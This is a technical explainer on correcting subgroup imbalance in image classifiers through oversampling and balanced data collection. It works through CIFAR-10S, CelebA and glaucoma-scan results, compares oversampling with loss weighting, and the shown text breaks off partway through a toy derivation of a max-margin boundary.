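# Oversampling and Collecting Balanced Data to Correct Subgroup Imbalance in Image Training Sets

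## How an unbalanced training set biases an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of thousands or millions of correctly labeled pictures. They can learn any regularity in that set, including ones their builders never wanted. If most of the programmers in the set are men, a network can come to treat a man's face as evidence for "programmer". If hardly any of the people in it have dark skin, the network has few examples from which to learn how dark-skinned faces vary. Engineers commonly try to correct these problems by showing the network the rare pictures repeatedly, called oversampling, or by collecting new pictures until the numbers even out. Whether either method works depends on what caused the bias.

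The class is what the classifier predicts. An attribute is some other property that divides the pictures, such as whether a picture is in colour or the sex of the person in it. A subgroup is all the pictures that share one value of an attribute, whatever their class. A cell is all the pictures that share both a class and an attribute value. For example, the grayscale pictures are a subgroup and the grayscale cats are a cell. Many papers call a cell a "group", including *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for comparing bias repairs.

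Training consists of lowering a number called the loss. For each training picture the network assigns a probability to every class, and the loss is small if the right class received a high one. The usual form, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability: a probability of 0.9 on the right class costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. An optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to bring down the average over all N training pictures:

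average loss = (1/N) × (loss on picture 1 + loss on picture 2 + … + loss on picture N)

Every picture has the same weight in this average, so a cell with few pictures has little influence on it.

A large network can reach nearly zero training loss partly by fitting quirks of individual pictures. It overfits when this fit doesn't carry over to pictures outside the training set. Data augmentation makes such fitting harder by randomly changing each picture every time it comes up in training. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) used a typical recipe. They padded each small picture by four pixels on every side, then took a random crop of the original size from the padded picture or its mirror image. They trained this way for 200 epochs, or full passes through the training set.

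### Two ways for a subgroup to be rare

A subgroup can be scarce in every class of a training set. Suppose there are ten classes of 5,000 pictures, and each class has 250 grayscale pictures and 4,750 colour ones. Only 5% of the pictures are grayscale, so the network sees few examples of how a cat or a ship looks without colour. Being grayscale does not help predict a picture's class, because the proportion is the same in all ten classes. But because grayscale examples are scarce, the network will probably do somewhat worse on grayscale pictures of every class.

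A subgroup can also be plentiful overall but scarce within particular classes. The attribute that defines the subgroup then helps predict the class, and the network can learn to use it. This is a spurious correlation, a link between attribute and class that holds in the training set but should not guide predictions. A network that relies on it tends to misclassify images as the classes that usually went with their attribute value in training.

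Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote about the advice to collect more representative data first. They accept it for datasets with unreasonably few people with darker skin, as in the well-known audit of commercial face-analysis systems. They doubt that it is always workable when a dataset accurately reflects a skew in the world. Their real-world example is CelebA, a large set of celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling" and "bald". Of the 39 labels they trained on, 21 occur more often with women and 18 more often with men, and the skew toward one sex averages 80% when a label is present.

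Real datasets often have both faults, which makes their effects hard to separate. So Wang and colleagues built a dataset with only the second.

### CIFAR-10S

They started with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, spread evenly over ten object classes. They converted 5% of the pictures to grayscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five, leaving the rest in colour. They called the result CIFAR-10 Skewed, or CIFAR-10S. The table compares its cell counts with those of the invented example above.

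| Training set | Classes | Colour pictures per class | Grayscale pictures per class | Colour in total | Grayscale in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale rare everywhere | all ten | 4,750 | 250 | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10S | five colour-heavy | 4,750 | 250 | 23,750 | 1,250 |
| CIFAR-10S | five grayscale-heavy | 250 | 4,750 | 1,250 | 23,750 |
| CIFAR-10S | all ten | | | 25,000 | 25,000 |

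CIFAR-10S has 25,000 images in each subgroup and 5,000 in each class, so counting subgroups or classes separately would not reveal its skew. The skew appears only in the counts for each combination of class and subgroup.

For testing, Wang and colleagues made two copies of the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, one in colour and one in grayscale, so each of the twenty combinations of class and colour format has 1,000 pictures. The network still chooses among only ten classes and is not scored on telling colour from grayscale.

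The design has some advantages over using photographs of people. The experimenter can set the exact strength of the link between colour and class. A colour picture contains strictly more information than its grayscale copy, so a poor score on colour pictures can't be explained by their being harder to classify. Fairness and accuracy also don't trade off on the test set, because a network that ignored the link would improve on both.

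### Why colour pays during training

On CIFAR-10S, a network could use colour alone to help guess a picture's class. Each colour-heavy class supplies 4,750 (19%) of the 25,000 colour pictures, and each grayscale-heavy class supplies 250 (1%). Before considering shape, the prior odds are therefore 19 to 1 that a colour picture belongs to a given colour-heavy class rather than a given grayscale-heavy one.

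Predicting with these odds lowers the training loss straight away. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. One that assigned 19% to each class matching the attribute and 1% to each of the others would average 0.95 × 1.66 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 1.81. Detecting colour is far easier than telling a cat from a dog at 32 by 32 pixels, so the network can cut its loss by half a unit before it has learned anything about animals. On a test set with equal cells, the same predictions would average 0.5 × 1.66 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 3.13, which is worse than guessing evenly, but the training loss does not reflect this.

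The prior goes on mattering once the network has learned shapes. Suppose cats are a colour-heavy class and dogs a grayscale-heavy one, and the network is looking at a colour picture of an ambiguous small animal. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cat over dog = prior odds × (how well the shape fits a cat ÷ how well it fits a dog)

When the prior odds favour cat by 19 to 1, the classifier still labels a picture cat if its shape fits a dog ten times better, because the combined odds favour cat by 1.9 to 1. It answers dog only if the shape favours dog by more than 19 to 1. In a test set with cells of equal size, the right threshold is 1 to 1, so the bias lowers accuracy on pictures whose shape favours dog by a ratio between 1 and 19. Clear pictures of dogs pass both thresholds, so the classifier still labels them correctly.

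This argument applies to the best possible predictor for the training distribution, which a real network only approximates. But it explains why even a well-built network can be biased, because relying on colour is the correct policy for pictures drawn the way the training pictures were.

### What happened with ResNet-18

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on CIFAR-10S and tested it on the colour copy of the test set. They then trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with every picture in grayscale, and again with every picture in colour.

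| Training set | Accuracy on colour test pictures |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S (half colour, half grayscale, skewed by class) | 89.0% ± 0.5 |
| All grayscale | 93.0% ± 0.2 |
| All colour | 95.1% |

Surprisingly, the network in the middle row, trained only on grayscale pictures, did better on colour pictures than the skewed network, which had trained on 25,000 of them. On 10,000 test pictures, the skewed network made about 1,100 mistakes, the grayscale one about 700 and the colour one about 490.

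This comparison also shows that the link between colour and class lowers accuracy, and that the problem is not simply a shortage of colour pictures of the grayscale-heavy classes in CIFAR-10S. The all-grayscale set has no colour pictures at all, yet training on it, which removes the link, raised accuracy by four points. Training with colour but without the link added another 2.1 points. The skewed network also scored 88.0% on the grayscale test copy, for a mean of 88.5% over both copies, so the bias lowers accuracy on both colour and grayscale images.

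Wang and colleagues used a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, to see where the mistakes fell. On the all-colour test set, the classifier predicts the five colour-heavy classes too often. The excess is limited, because at 89% accuracy only about 1,100 pictures are misclassified. Those five classes could therefore receive at most about 6,100 of the 10,000 predictions, compared with about 5,000 from an unbiased classifier.

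The same paper also measures the bias in a second way, and the result falls within that range. For each class, the paper takes the test pictures that the network assigned to it, finds the share from whichever subgroup is more common among them, and subtracts one half, then averages the results over the ten classes. A score of zero means that colour and grayscale pictures are assigned to every class equally often. The network trained on skewed data scored 0.074, so on average about 57% of the pictures assigned to a class came from a single subgroup. This bias is moderate, but the colour and grayscale pictures were otherwise identical.

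The same network reached zero training loss, which means it correctly classified even the 2,500 training pictures in the rare cells. Its training accuracy therefore showed no sign of the bias.

### Colour is a stand-in

Wang and colleagues used colour as a stand-in for attributes such as gender, and they admit that the analogy "wears thin". They treat colour and grayscale as two separate categories, whereas gender is more fluid. A program that tells colour from grayscale is also much easier to build than one that recognises gender. Turning a picture gray is a simple linear operation on its pixels, while gender shows in a photograph in far more complicated ways.

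The size of the bias depends on how different the subgroups look, which matters to anyone applying these results to photographs of people. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It kept each class at 80% from one subgroup and 20% from the other, and replaced the grayscale conversion with a series of increasingly strong distortions. With no distortion, the two subgroups are identical and the accuracy gap between them is zero by construction. Shuffling the red, green and blue channels opened a gap of 27 points in the worst class. Adding a diagonal line increased it to 40, adding noise and a second line to 55, and also rotating and inverting the picture to 59. Overall accuracy fell from 86.8% to 62.9% across the series, partly because the distorted pictures are harder to recognise. The results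 therefore mix difficulty with bias, but the 27-point gap is hard to attribute to difficulty alone because shuffling the channels leaves every shape intact.

The bias also depends on the degree of skew, and CIFAR-10S, at 95%, is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of a better training method over the ordinary one grew with the skew. Moslemi and colleagues measured how the skew affects a plain network trained on the full set. Their figures are averages over ten runs, and the prior odds in the second column follow from the skew.

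| Share of each class from its larger subgroup | Prior odds | Largest gap between subgroups in one class | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 14.1 points | 75.2% |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 26.3 points | 74.0% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 42.7 points | 70.7% |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 52.6 points | 68.4% |

Even a 60–40 split left a gap of 14 points in the worst class. I would trust the table's overall trend but not its exact figures, because the paper's main experiment, at 90%, gave a gap of 49 points and an accuracy of 69.7%, both slightly better than in the 85% row.

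Researchers still use CIFAR-10S as a controlled test. Moslemi and colleagues used it in 2026 to check whether compressing a training set into a few synthetic images makes bias worse. *FairDD* (2024) had already applied the same skewing procedure to larger datasets built from ImageNet. CIFAR-10S is no longer the default, however, and is not among the seven datasets in the 2025 VB-Mitigator framework. Related datasets also have confusingly similar names. For example, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) builds a two-class "CIFAR-10B" in which the attribute is visual noise, present in 20% of one class and 80% of the other.

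### Measuring the fault

The first check is a table of image counts, with a row for each class and a column for each attribute value. The only extra data it requires is attribute labels. Low counts throughout a column mean that the subgroup is rare in every class, while a column with low counts in some rows and high counts in others may indicate a spurious correlation between the attribute and the class. The table can only reveal skew in labeled attributes.

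The counts describe the training set, but finding out what the classifier does requires test images from every cell, preferably in equal numbers. If the test set has the same skew as the training set, relying on the attribute raises accuracy, just as it did in training. On a balanced test set, this reliance no longer helps and shows up as lower accuracy.

When a test set is fixed and unbalanced, its pictures can be weighted to correct for the imbalance. For CelebA, Wang and colleagues weighted the pictures with each label so that men and women counted equally. If 80 women and 20 men have a label, each woman's picture gets a weight of 100/160, or 0.625, and each man's gets 100/40, or 2.5. This only works if there are pictures for every combination of sex and label, so they dropped five of the 39 labels, including goatee and moustache, for which the evaluation data lacked a combination.

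A single accuracy figure can hide gaps between subgroups, even on a balanced test set, because it averages over them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, built a milder CIFAR-10S with an 80–20 split and a test set that held every picture in both colour and grayscale. A small network scored 79.6% overall, but the difference in accuracy between a class's colour and grayscale pictures averaged 15.6 points across classes and reached 31.3 in the worst class. Since both halves of the test set show the same objects, only the presence or absence of colour could have produced these gaps. A control network trained on every CIFAR-10 picture in both forms did not show this unfairness.

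Fairness researchers call these gaps the "difference of equalized odds". Equalized odds requires that predictions not depend on the subgroup among images of the same true class. The largest gap is more alarming, but the average gap is more stable, so both are worth reporting.

Another summary is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst. Sarridis and colleagues recommend reporting it with the plain average over cells, because a model can be sensitive to one attribute value and indifferent to another, and accuracy on a balanced test set alone does not show this. They tested repair methods on a skewed version of CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was gender. Two of the methods averaged 82.5% over the cells but scored 58.6% and 52.1% in their worst cells. Results varied by several points across five runs, which is too much to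 rank the two methods reliably. The drops of about 24 and 30 points from average to worst cell are far too large to be noise.

Noise is the main practical problem with all measures of this kind, because slicing a test set into cells leaves few pictures in each. If a classifier's true accuracy in a cell is p and the cell has n test pictures, the measured accuracy will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

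of the truth in 95% of samples. At 90% accuracy, 100 pictures give a margin of about ±6 points, and 1,000 give about ±2. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. Comparing two cells is harder still. With 100 separate pictures in each, the margin on the difference is about ±8 points, so a repair that narrows a true gap from 10 points to 5 could easily look like a failure, or like a complete success. Using the same pictures in both subgroups, as the colour and grayscale copies do, makes the comparison sharper, though photographs of people rarely allow it. The ± figures that Wang and colleagues give for ResNet-18 are a separate matter: they describe how much the result varied over five training runs on one fixed test set.

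Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the CIFAR-10 test images by background colour, using seven colours and a category for everything else. A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way was over 90% accurate overall, but within classes such as airplane, bird and deer, its accuracy was much lower on some backgrounds than on others. Neither common augmentation methods nor pretraining on the much larger ImageNet removed these differences.

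Nobody skewed those pictures on purpose, so the study is good evidence that such gaps arise in ordinary data, but the exact size of the gaps is less certain. Each class has 1,000 test pictures spread unevenly over eight background categories, an average of 125 per category. Even if the true accuracy were 90% against every background, the lowest of the eight measured accuracies would typically be about 86% by chance. A lowest accuracy of 86% would therefore be little evidence of a real gap, whereas chance would be very unlikely to produce one of 60%. Chiu and colleagues also labelled only test pictures, so their data cannot show whether the backgrounds with low accuracy were rare in training. Checking this would require labelling the training pictures in the same way and counting how many of each class have each background.

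## Oversampling with replacement, step by step

Once every training image has a class label and an attribute label, oversampling needs only the number of images in each class-attribute cell. It changes how often each image appears in training, but not the images, the network or the loss.

### The procedure

Oversampling starts by counting the images in each cell and giving every image a weight of 1 divided by the size of its cell. For example, each image gets a weight of 1/250 in a cell of 250 and 1/4,750 in a cell of 4,750. Training then runs as usual, except that each batch (the small set of images, often 128, used for one step of the optimiser) is drawn at random using these weights instead of taken from a shuffled list. The weights in each cell add up to 1, so every cell gets the same share of the draws on average. Images are drawn with replacement, so the same image can appear more than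 once in an epoch or even in a batch.

```
for each training image i:
    weight[i] = 1 / (number of training images in the cell of i)
prob[i] = weight[i] / (number of cells)

for each epoch:
    repeat (draws per epoch / batch size) times:
        draw a batch using prob, with replacement
        crop and flip each drawn image afresh
        take one optimiser step on the batch's average loss
    measure accuracy in every cell of the untouched validation set
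keep the network from the best epoch
```

A sampler can get the same result in two steps, by picking a cell with equal probability and then a random image from that cell. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines "upsampling", another name for oversampling, this way for classes, with a label picked first and then an image with that label. Neither version helps a cell that has no images.

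The test set and the validation set, which engineers use to choose settings and a stopping point, should both keep their original images. The split has to come before the oversampling. Otherwise copies of one image end up on both sides of the split, and a model can score well by memorising. Copying images within the test set is less harmful but can still mislead. In *MultiFair*, Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) balanced the training, validation and test sets alike in one experiment on detecting glaucoma. One of their test sets has 251 Asian and 2,318 White patients. Copying the 251 until they number 2,318 adds no new patients, so a margin of error based on the larger number would be about three times too narrow. Engineers can get a balanced score without copies by computing the accuracy in each cell and averaging the results.

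The validation set does need attribute labels. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested cell-balanced sampling on two image datasets and two text datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% when they chose the settings and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and was 17 points lower when they chose them by average accuracy.

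### Draw counts on CIFAR-10S

CIFAR-10S has ten classes, each split 95 to 5 between colour and grayscale, which gives ten cells of 4,750 images and ten of 250. If an epoch stays at 50,000 draws, each cell receives 2,500. An image in a small cell then appears 2,500/250 = 10 times per epoch on average, and an image in a large cell 2,500/4,750 = 0.53 times. Raising the average for large-cell images to once per epoch takes 4,750 draws per cell, which lengthens the epoch to 95,000 draws.

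| | Ordinary training | Oversampling, 50,000 draws per epoch | Oversampling, 95,000 draws per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare image, times per epoch | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Common image, times per epoch | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Rare image, times in 200 epochs | 200 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Common image, times in 200 epochs | 200 | 105 | 200 |
| All draws in 200 epochs | 10 million | 10 million | 19 million |

Because each epoch is longer, 200 epochs take 1.9 times as much computing. But an epoch is mostly a way of counting draws, and stopping after 105 of the longer epochs gives about ten million draws, with each rare image again appearing about 2,000 times. Wang and colleagues cut the optimiser's step size tenfold every 50 epochs, and anyone who changes the length of an epoch should space those cuts by the number of draws instead.

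These counts are averages, and the actual counts vary from epoch to epoch. With a mean of 0.53, a common image has a 59% chance of not appearing in a given epoch. Even in the 95,000-draw version, the chance is 37%. This evens out over 200 epochs, but in a short run some common images may hardly appear. In *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance*, Panigrahi and Zhu (2024) avoided the problem by including every image once and then adding random repeats from the rare classes. On CIFAR-10S, that would mean all 50,000 images plus 4,500 random repeats in each rare cell, or 95,000 in total.

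### Why balancing classes does not balance cells

Many training programs have a built-in option to balance classes, but it would do nothing on CIFAR-10S because the classes are already equal in size. Balancing colour against grayscale would also do nothing, because those two groups are equal in size too.

On real data, class balancing usually has some effect, but it doesn't change the link between class and attribute. The table below shows this for the CelebA task of recognising blond hair. The cell counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, and the remaining columns are calculated from them.

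| Cell | Images | Share of draws, ordinary | Share, balanced by class | Share, balanced by cell | Draws per image per epoch, balanced by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% | 29 |
| Other women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 25.9% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Other men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 25% | 0.61 |

Balancing by class draws each blond man and each blond woman about three times as often as before. The odds of being blond rise by a factor of 5.7 for both sexes, so a woman's odds remain 15 times a man's, as in the original set. Only balancing by cell brings that ratio down to 1. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during long training with class-balanced draws.

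Class balancing can still help. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. On this CelebA task, worst-group accuracy was 79.7% for ordinary training, 82.9% for class-balanced draws and 84.3% for cell-balanced draws. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the figures were 85.5%, 86.1% and 87.6%. Cell balancing did best on both, but it beat class balancing by only 1.4 points on CelebA, where results typically varied by about two points between runs, and by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, where they varied by 0.7 points with class balancing and 1.6 with cell balancing.

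*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test. Its design is based on a real case in which a chest X-ray classifier performed better for one sex, and balancing the data by sex had not helped. The classifier was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and men and women in the data had them at different rates.

To reproduce this, Alloula and colleagues gave each dataset a class, an attribute linked to the class, and a second attribute that only affected how strong the link was. In the X-ray set, the class was fluid around the lungs, the linked attribute was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. Overall, 87.5% of images followed the link, with 95% doing so for one value of the second attribute and 80% for the other. An ordinary network was 89.8% accurate on validation X-rays with the same skew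 but only 65.9% accurate on a balanced test set.

They then balanced the images in different ways and measured how far the resulting draws were from an even split across the eight combinations of class and the two attributes. The measure is a KL divergence, calculated as the average over the eight combinations of ln(1/8 ÷ the combination's share of the draws), so it is zero for an even split. (The paper's formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, but this order reproduces its figures.) The last column gives the lower of the accuracies in the two halves of the second attribute.

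| Draws balanced by | Distance from an even split | Accuracy in the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.527 | 70.5% |
| Class | 0.527 | 69.6% |
| Linked attribute | 0.527 | 69.6% |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% |
| Class and second attribute | 0.527 | 69.9% |
| Class and linked attribute | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Class and both attributes | 0 | 79.2% |

Balancing by the second attribute did not help, even though the accuracy gap appeared between its two halves. Balancing by class and the linked attribute raised accuracy on the worse half by more than seven points. These accuracies are averages over four datasets, one of them text, and over two methods, so they do not measure oversampling alone. One method is resampling, and the other puts extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. The distances, however, come directly from arithmetic, and the accuracies follow them closely.

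Assigning up to 10% of images to the wrong cell did little damage, and both methods still beat ordinary training with more errors than that. Splitting cells further at random made no significant difference, so it seems safer to divide the data too finely than to leave out the attribute that matters. However, finer division repeats some images more often. In this design, the most-repeated images appear four times per epoch with four cells and ten times with eight.

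### The same expected gradient as loss weighting

Instead of drawing rare images more often, an engineer can draw all images equally and multiply the loss on each by a weight. This is loss weighting. Its average effect on the network is identical, and the proof takes two lines. Write g for an image's gradient, the list of rates at which its loss changes with each of the network's internal numbers. The optimiser moves against this gradient. Let n be the size of the image's cell, K the number of cells and N the number of images. The expected gradient of a single draw is

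oversampling: sum over all images of 1/(K × n) × g

loss weighting: sum over all images of 1/N × N/(K × n) × g

In the first line, 1/(K × n) is the chance of drawing the image. In the second, every image has the same chance, 1/N, and its loss is weighted by N/(K × n). The N cancels, so the two sums are equal. On CIFAR-10S the weights are 50,000/(20 × 250) = 10 for a rare image and 0.53 for a common one. They equal the expected number of draws per image in the 50,000-draw epoch.

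Some recipes set the weight to 1 for common images and to the ratio of cell sizes, here 19, for rare ones. This keeps the groups balanced but makes gradients 1.9 times as large on average, so training may need a smaller step size.

Loss weighting and oversampling still behave differently in training, because each update uses the gradient from one batch rather than the expected gradient. An ordinary batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10S contains 6.4 rare images on average, but about 4% of batches contain two or fewer. Loss weighting counts each rare image ten times, so their total influence varies a lot from batch to batch. With oversampling, a batch contains about 64 rare images, with a standard deviation of about six.

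An, Ying and Zhu (2020) calculated the size of this effect in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Let R be the average squared size of the gradient on rare images and C the average on common images. For a single draw from CIFAR-10S, their formulas give an average squared gradient of 0.5R + 0.5C with oversampling and 5R + 0.26C with loss weighting. If R and C are equal, the average is about five times as large with loss weighting. If the network does much worse on rare images, so that R is much larger than C, the ratio approaches ten.

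They also built a tiny example, with one adjustable number, θ, and two groups of data, in which the difference decides the outcome. The loss has two low points, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, and the one at 1 is lower because its group makes up 60% of the population. But that group supplies only 10% of the training data, so loss weighting multiplies its loss by six. Near θ = 1, only this group has any gradient. With a step size of 0.5, each draw from it moves θ by three times its distance from 1, so θ ends up on the other side of 1, twice as far away. Starting from 1.1, θ goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, where the other group's gradient moves it to the worse low point. With oversampling, each draw from the same group halves the distance instead, and θ settles at 1.

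The example shows a risk rather than a typical result, because a real network has millions of adjustable numbers, and large batches and small steps reduce the problem. A smaller step size makes loss weighting less likely to overshoot, but in a second example An and colleagues found that it could still drift to the worse low point with a step size of 0.12.

Oversampling also benefits more from data augmentation than loss weighting does. Wang and colleagues' padded crops and flips can produce 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of an image. Over 200 epochs with loss weighting, each rare image appears 200 times, and random choice would typically cover about 115 of those versions. With oversampling, it appears 2,000 times, which covers practically all of them. The advantage is limited because every version still shows the same cat.

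Loss weighting is more convenient than oversampling when images have several labels. A photograph of a smiling, bald man belongs to one cell for "smiling" and another for "bald", and a single drawing probability can't suit both. If the network has a separate loss for each label, each loss can have its own weight. Panigrahi and Zhu ran into this problem with satellite images of the Amazon, most of which have at least two of 17 labels. Oversampling images of slash-and-burn clearing also repeated the label for ordinary forest, so they could balance the labels only roughly. Weighting the whole image's loss had the same side effect.

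The experiment is a poor test of whether weighting or oversampling works better, because the oversampling was much stronger than any of the weights. Weights of 1.5 to 10 on the rarest labels made no consistent difference, while oversampling generally helped those labels. But oversampling raised labels with around 200 images to about 30,000, or roughly 150 repeats per image.

### Gains on CIFAR-10S and CelebA

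Wang and colleagues oversampled CIFAR-10S by cell and trained the same ResNet-18 with the same crops and flips as before. Mean accuracy over the colour and grayscale test copies rose from 88.5% ± 0.3 to 89.1% ± 0.4. The margins are two standard deviations over five runs, and they just overlap. On 20,000 test images, the gain is about 120 fewer mistakes out of 2,300. Nearly all of it was on grayscale images, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.1%. Accuracy on colour images rose from 89.0% to 89.2%. Without the crops and flips, the oversampled network reached only 79.2%.

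Although the draws were perfectly balanced, the bias score, where zero means no bias, fell only from 0.074 to 0.066. A likely reason is that both networks reached zero training loss. Once a network fits a rare image with near certainty, the gradient from that image is close to zero, so drawing it again changes almost nothing.

The gain was slightly larger, from 89.2% to 90.1%, when the second subgroup consisted of cropped images (the central 28 by 28 pixels) instead of grayscale copies. Oversampling slightly lowered accuracy when the subgroups looked less alike.

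The result on CelebA was much better. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise labels such as "smiling". They scored it by average precision, which is calculated for each label by ranking the test images by the network's confidence. The score is higher when fewer images without the label rank near the top, and 100 is perfect. They weighted the score so that men and women with a label counted equally.

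| Method | Weighted average precision | Change in gender skew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 | +1.0 points |
| Penalising features that reveal gender | 71.9 | +1.9 points |
| Separate outputs for men and women, combined | 76.3 | −3.5 points |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −6.1 points |

The last column compares the images the network gave a label with those that truly have it. If women are 80% of the people who have a label and 81% of the people given it, the change is +1 point. Oversampling scored best on both measures, although the method in the third row had clearly beaten it on CIFAR-10S.

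Wang and colleagues' explanation is that oversampling does better when the subgroups look similar, the skew is mild and the dataset is large enough to avoid overfitting. CelebA fits the last two conditions better than CIFAR-10S. Its average skew is 80%, so each rare image is drawn about four times as often as a common one, against 19 times in CIFAR-10S, and its training set is more than three times as large. The evidence for similarity is the most direct, because the researchers varied how different the subgroups looked while holding the skew fixed. They did not vary skew or dataset size separately for oversampling, and the CelebA network had also been pretrained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10S figures come from five runs but the CelebA figures do not, so the 1.3-point lead over the third row is less certain than the 2.9-point gain over ordinary training.

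### Oversampling by subgroup on eye scans

Zubair and colleagues tested oversampling for glaucoma detection on a dataset where the visible imbalance was in group size. About 77% of patients in the whole dataset were White, 15% Black and 8.5% Asian. The training set had 6,000 patients, each with two kinds of eye scan. The researchers drew Black and Asian patients with replacement until each group matched the White one, which means they drew each Black patient about five times and each Asian patient about nine times on average. They balanced by race alone, not by race and diagnosis together. The score is the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it.

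| Patients | AUC, original data | AUC, oversampled by race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 89.0 ± 1.1 | 88.9 ± 1.4 |
| Black | 83.2 ± 0.7 | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| White | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 85.5 ± 0.6 |

None of these changes is larger than the variation between runs. In both columns, the network's training already adjusted for weaker groups, which may have left less for oversampling to improve. A simpler reason seems to be that rarity alone can't explain the gaps, since the rarest group, Asian patients, already had the highest score in the first column. Drawing the rarer patients more often did not close the gaps.

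Results on their second dataset, which pairs an eye image with the doctor's notes, show why the test set should not be oversampled. After oversampling by race, the AUC fell from 91.1 to 90.0 for Black patients and from 91.3 to 89.3 for White patients, and rose from 94.4 to 95.6 for Asian patients. The overall AUC still rose from 91.5 to 92.3, probably in large part because the balanced test set gave far more weight to Asian patients, who had the highest AUC.

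## Overfitting to repeated images

Drawing a rare image ten times as often gives it more influence on training but adds no new information. Medlin, Leyffer and Raghavan (2025), in *Sampling Imbalanced Data with Multi-objective Bilevel Optimization*, give the example of handwritten digits, where more upright zeros do not prepare a model for rotated zeros. Similarly, repeating the 250 grayscale cat images in CIFAR-10S adds no poses, backgrounds or lighting beyond those already in them.

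### How many images a balanced set is worth

Statisticians measure this limit with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average. If the images have weights w₁ to w_N,

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)² ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which equals N when all weights are equal. In a class of 4,750 colour and 250 grayscale images, balancing gives each colour image a weight of 1/4,750 and each grayscale image a weight of 1/250. The weights add up to 2 and their squares to 1/4,750 + 1/250, or 0.00421, so the effective sample size of the 5,000 images falls to 4/0.00421 = 950.

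The figure comes from the variance of a balanced average. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate what a network's average loss on this class would be if half its images were grayscale. The estimate is half the colour average plus half the grayscale average. If the loss has the same variance v in both cells, the variance of the estimate is ¼ × (v/4,750 + v/250), or v/950. A set of 475 colour and 475 grayscale images would give the same variance.

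Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the grayscale cell. Adding 250 new grayscale photographs would raise the effective sample size to about 1,810, while adding any number of colour images would not raise it above 1,000.

Balancing reduces the effective sample size more when the skew is greater. If a class has N images and a share p of them are in the rarer cell, balancing leaves an effective sample size of 4p(1 − p)N. That is 64% of N at an 80–20 split and 19% at 95–5. In CelebA, 1,387 of the 24,267 images of blond people show men, so balancing them by gender leaves an effective sample size of about 5,230.

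This figure measures the precision of an average and does not predict a network's accuracy. A network can learn to recognise ears and whiskers from colour cats and apply that to grayscale ones, so the full 5,000 images may be more useful for training than the figure implies. The benefit should shrink as the two subgroups look less alike.

### Why the effect of repetition can fade

Repeating images can also have no effect if a network fits its training data perfectly. In a toy example with one measurement, x, class A has two training images, at x = 0 and x = 1, and class B has one, at x = 3. The classifier labels everything above some boundary as B, so any boundary between 1 and 3 classifies all three images correctly. The maximum-margin boundary is 2, the point farthest from the nearest image on either side.

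Copying the B image any number of times adds images at 3, but the maximum-margin boundary stays at 2 because the distances don't change. A new B image at 2.2 moves the boundary to 1.6, halfway between 1 and 2.2. The classifier would then correctly label a B image at 1.8, which it would have labelled A before.

Long training tends towards this boundary because of the way the loss behaves. Let b be the boundary and let the classifier's log-odds for class B be s × (x − b), where the steepness s sets how confident it is. Once b separates the classes, a larger s makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss on every image, so s keeps growing. When s is large, the cross-entropy of an image at distance d from the boundary is close to e^(−sd). If the training set contains the B image c times, the total loss is about

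e^(−s(b − 1)) + c × e^(−s(3 − b))

The A image at 0 is too far away to matter. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best boundary for a given steepness:

b = 2 − ln(c) ÷ (2s)

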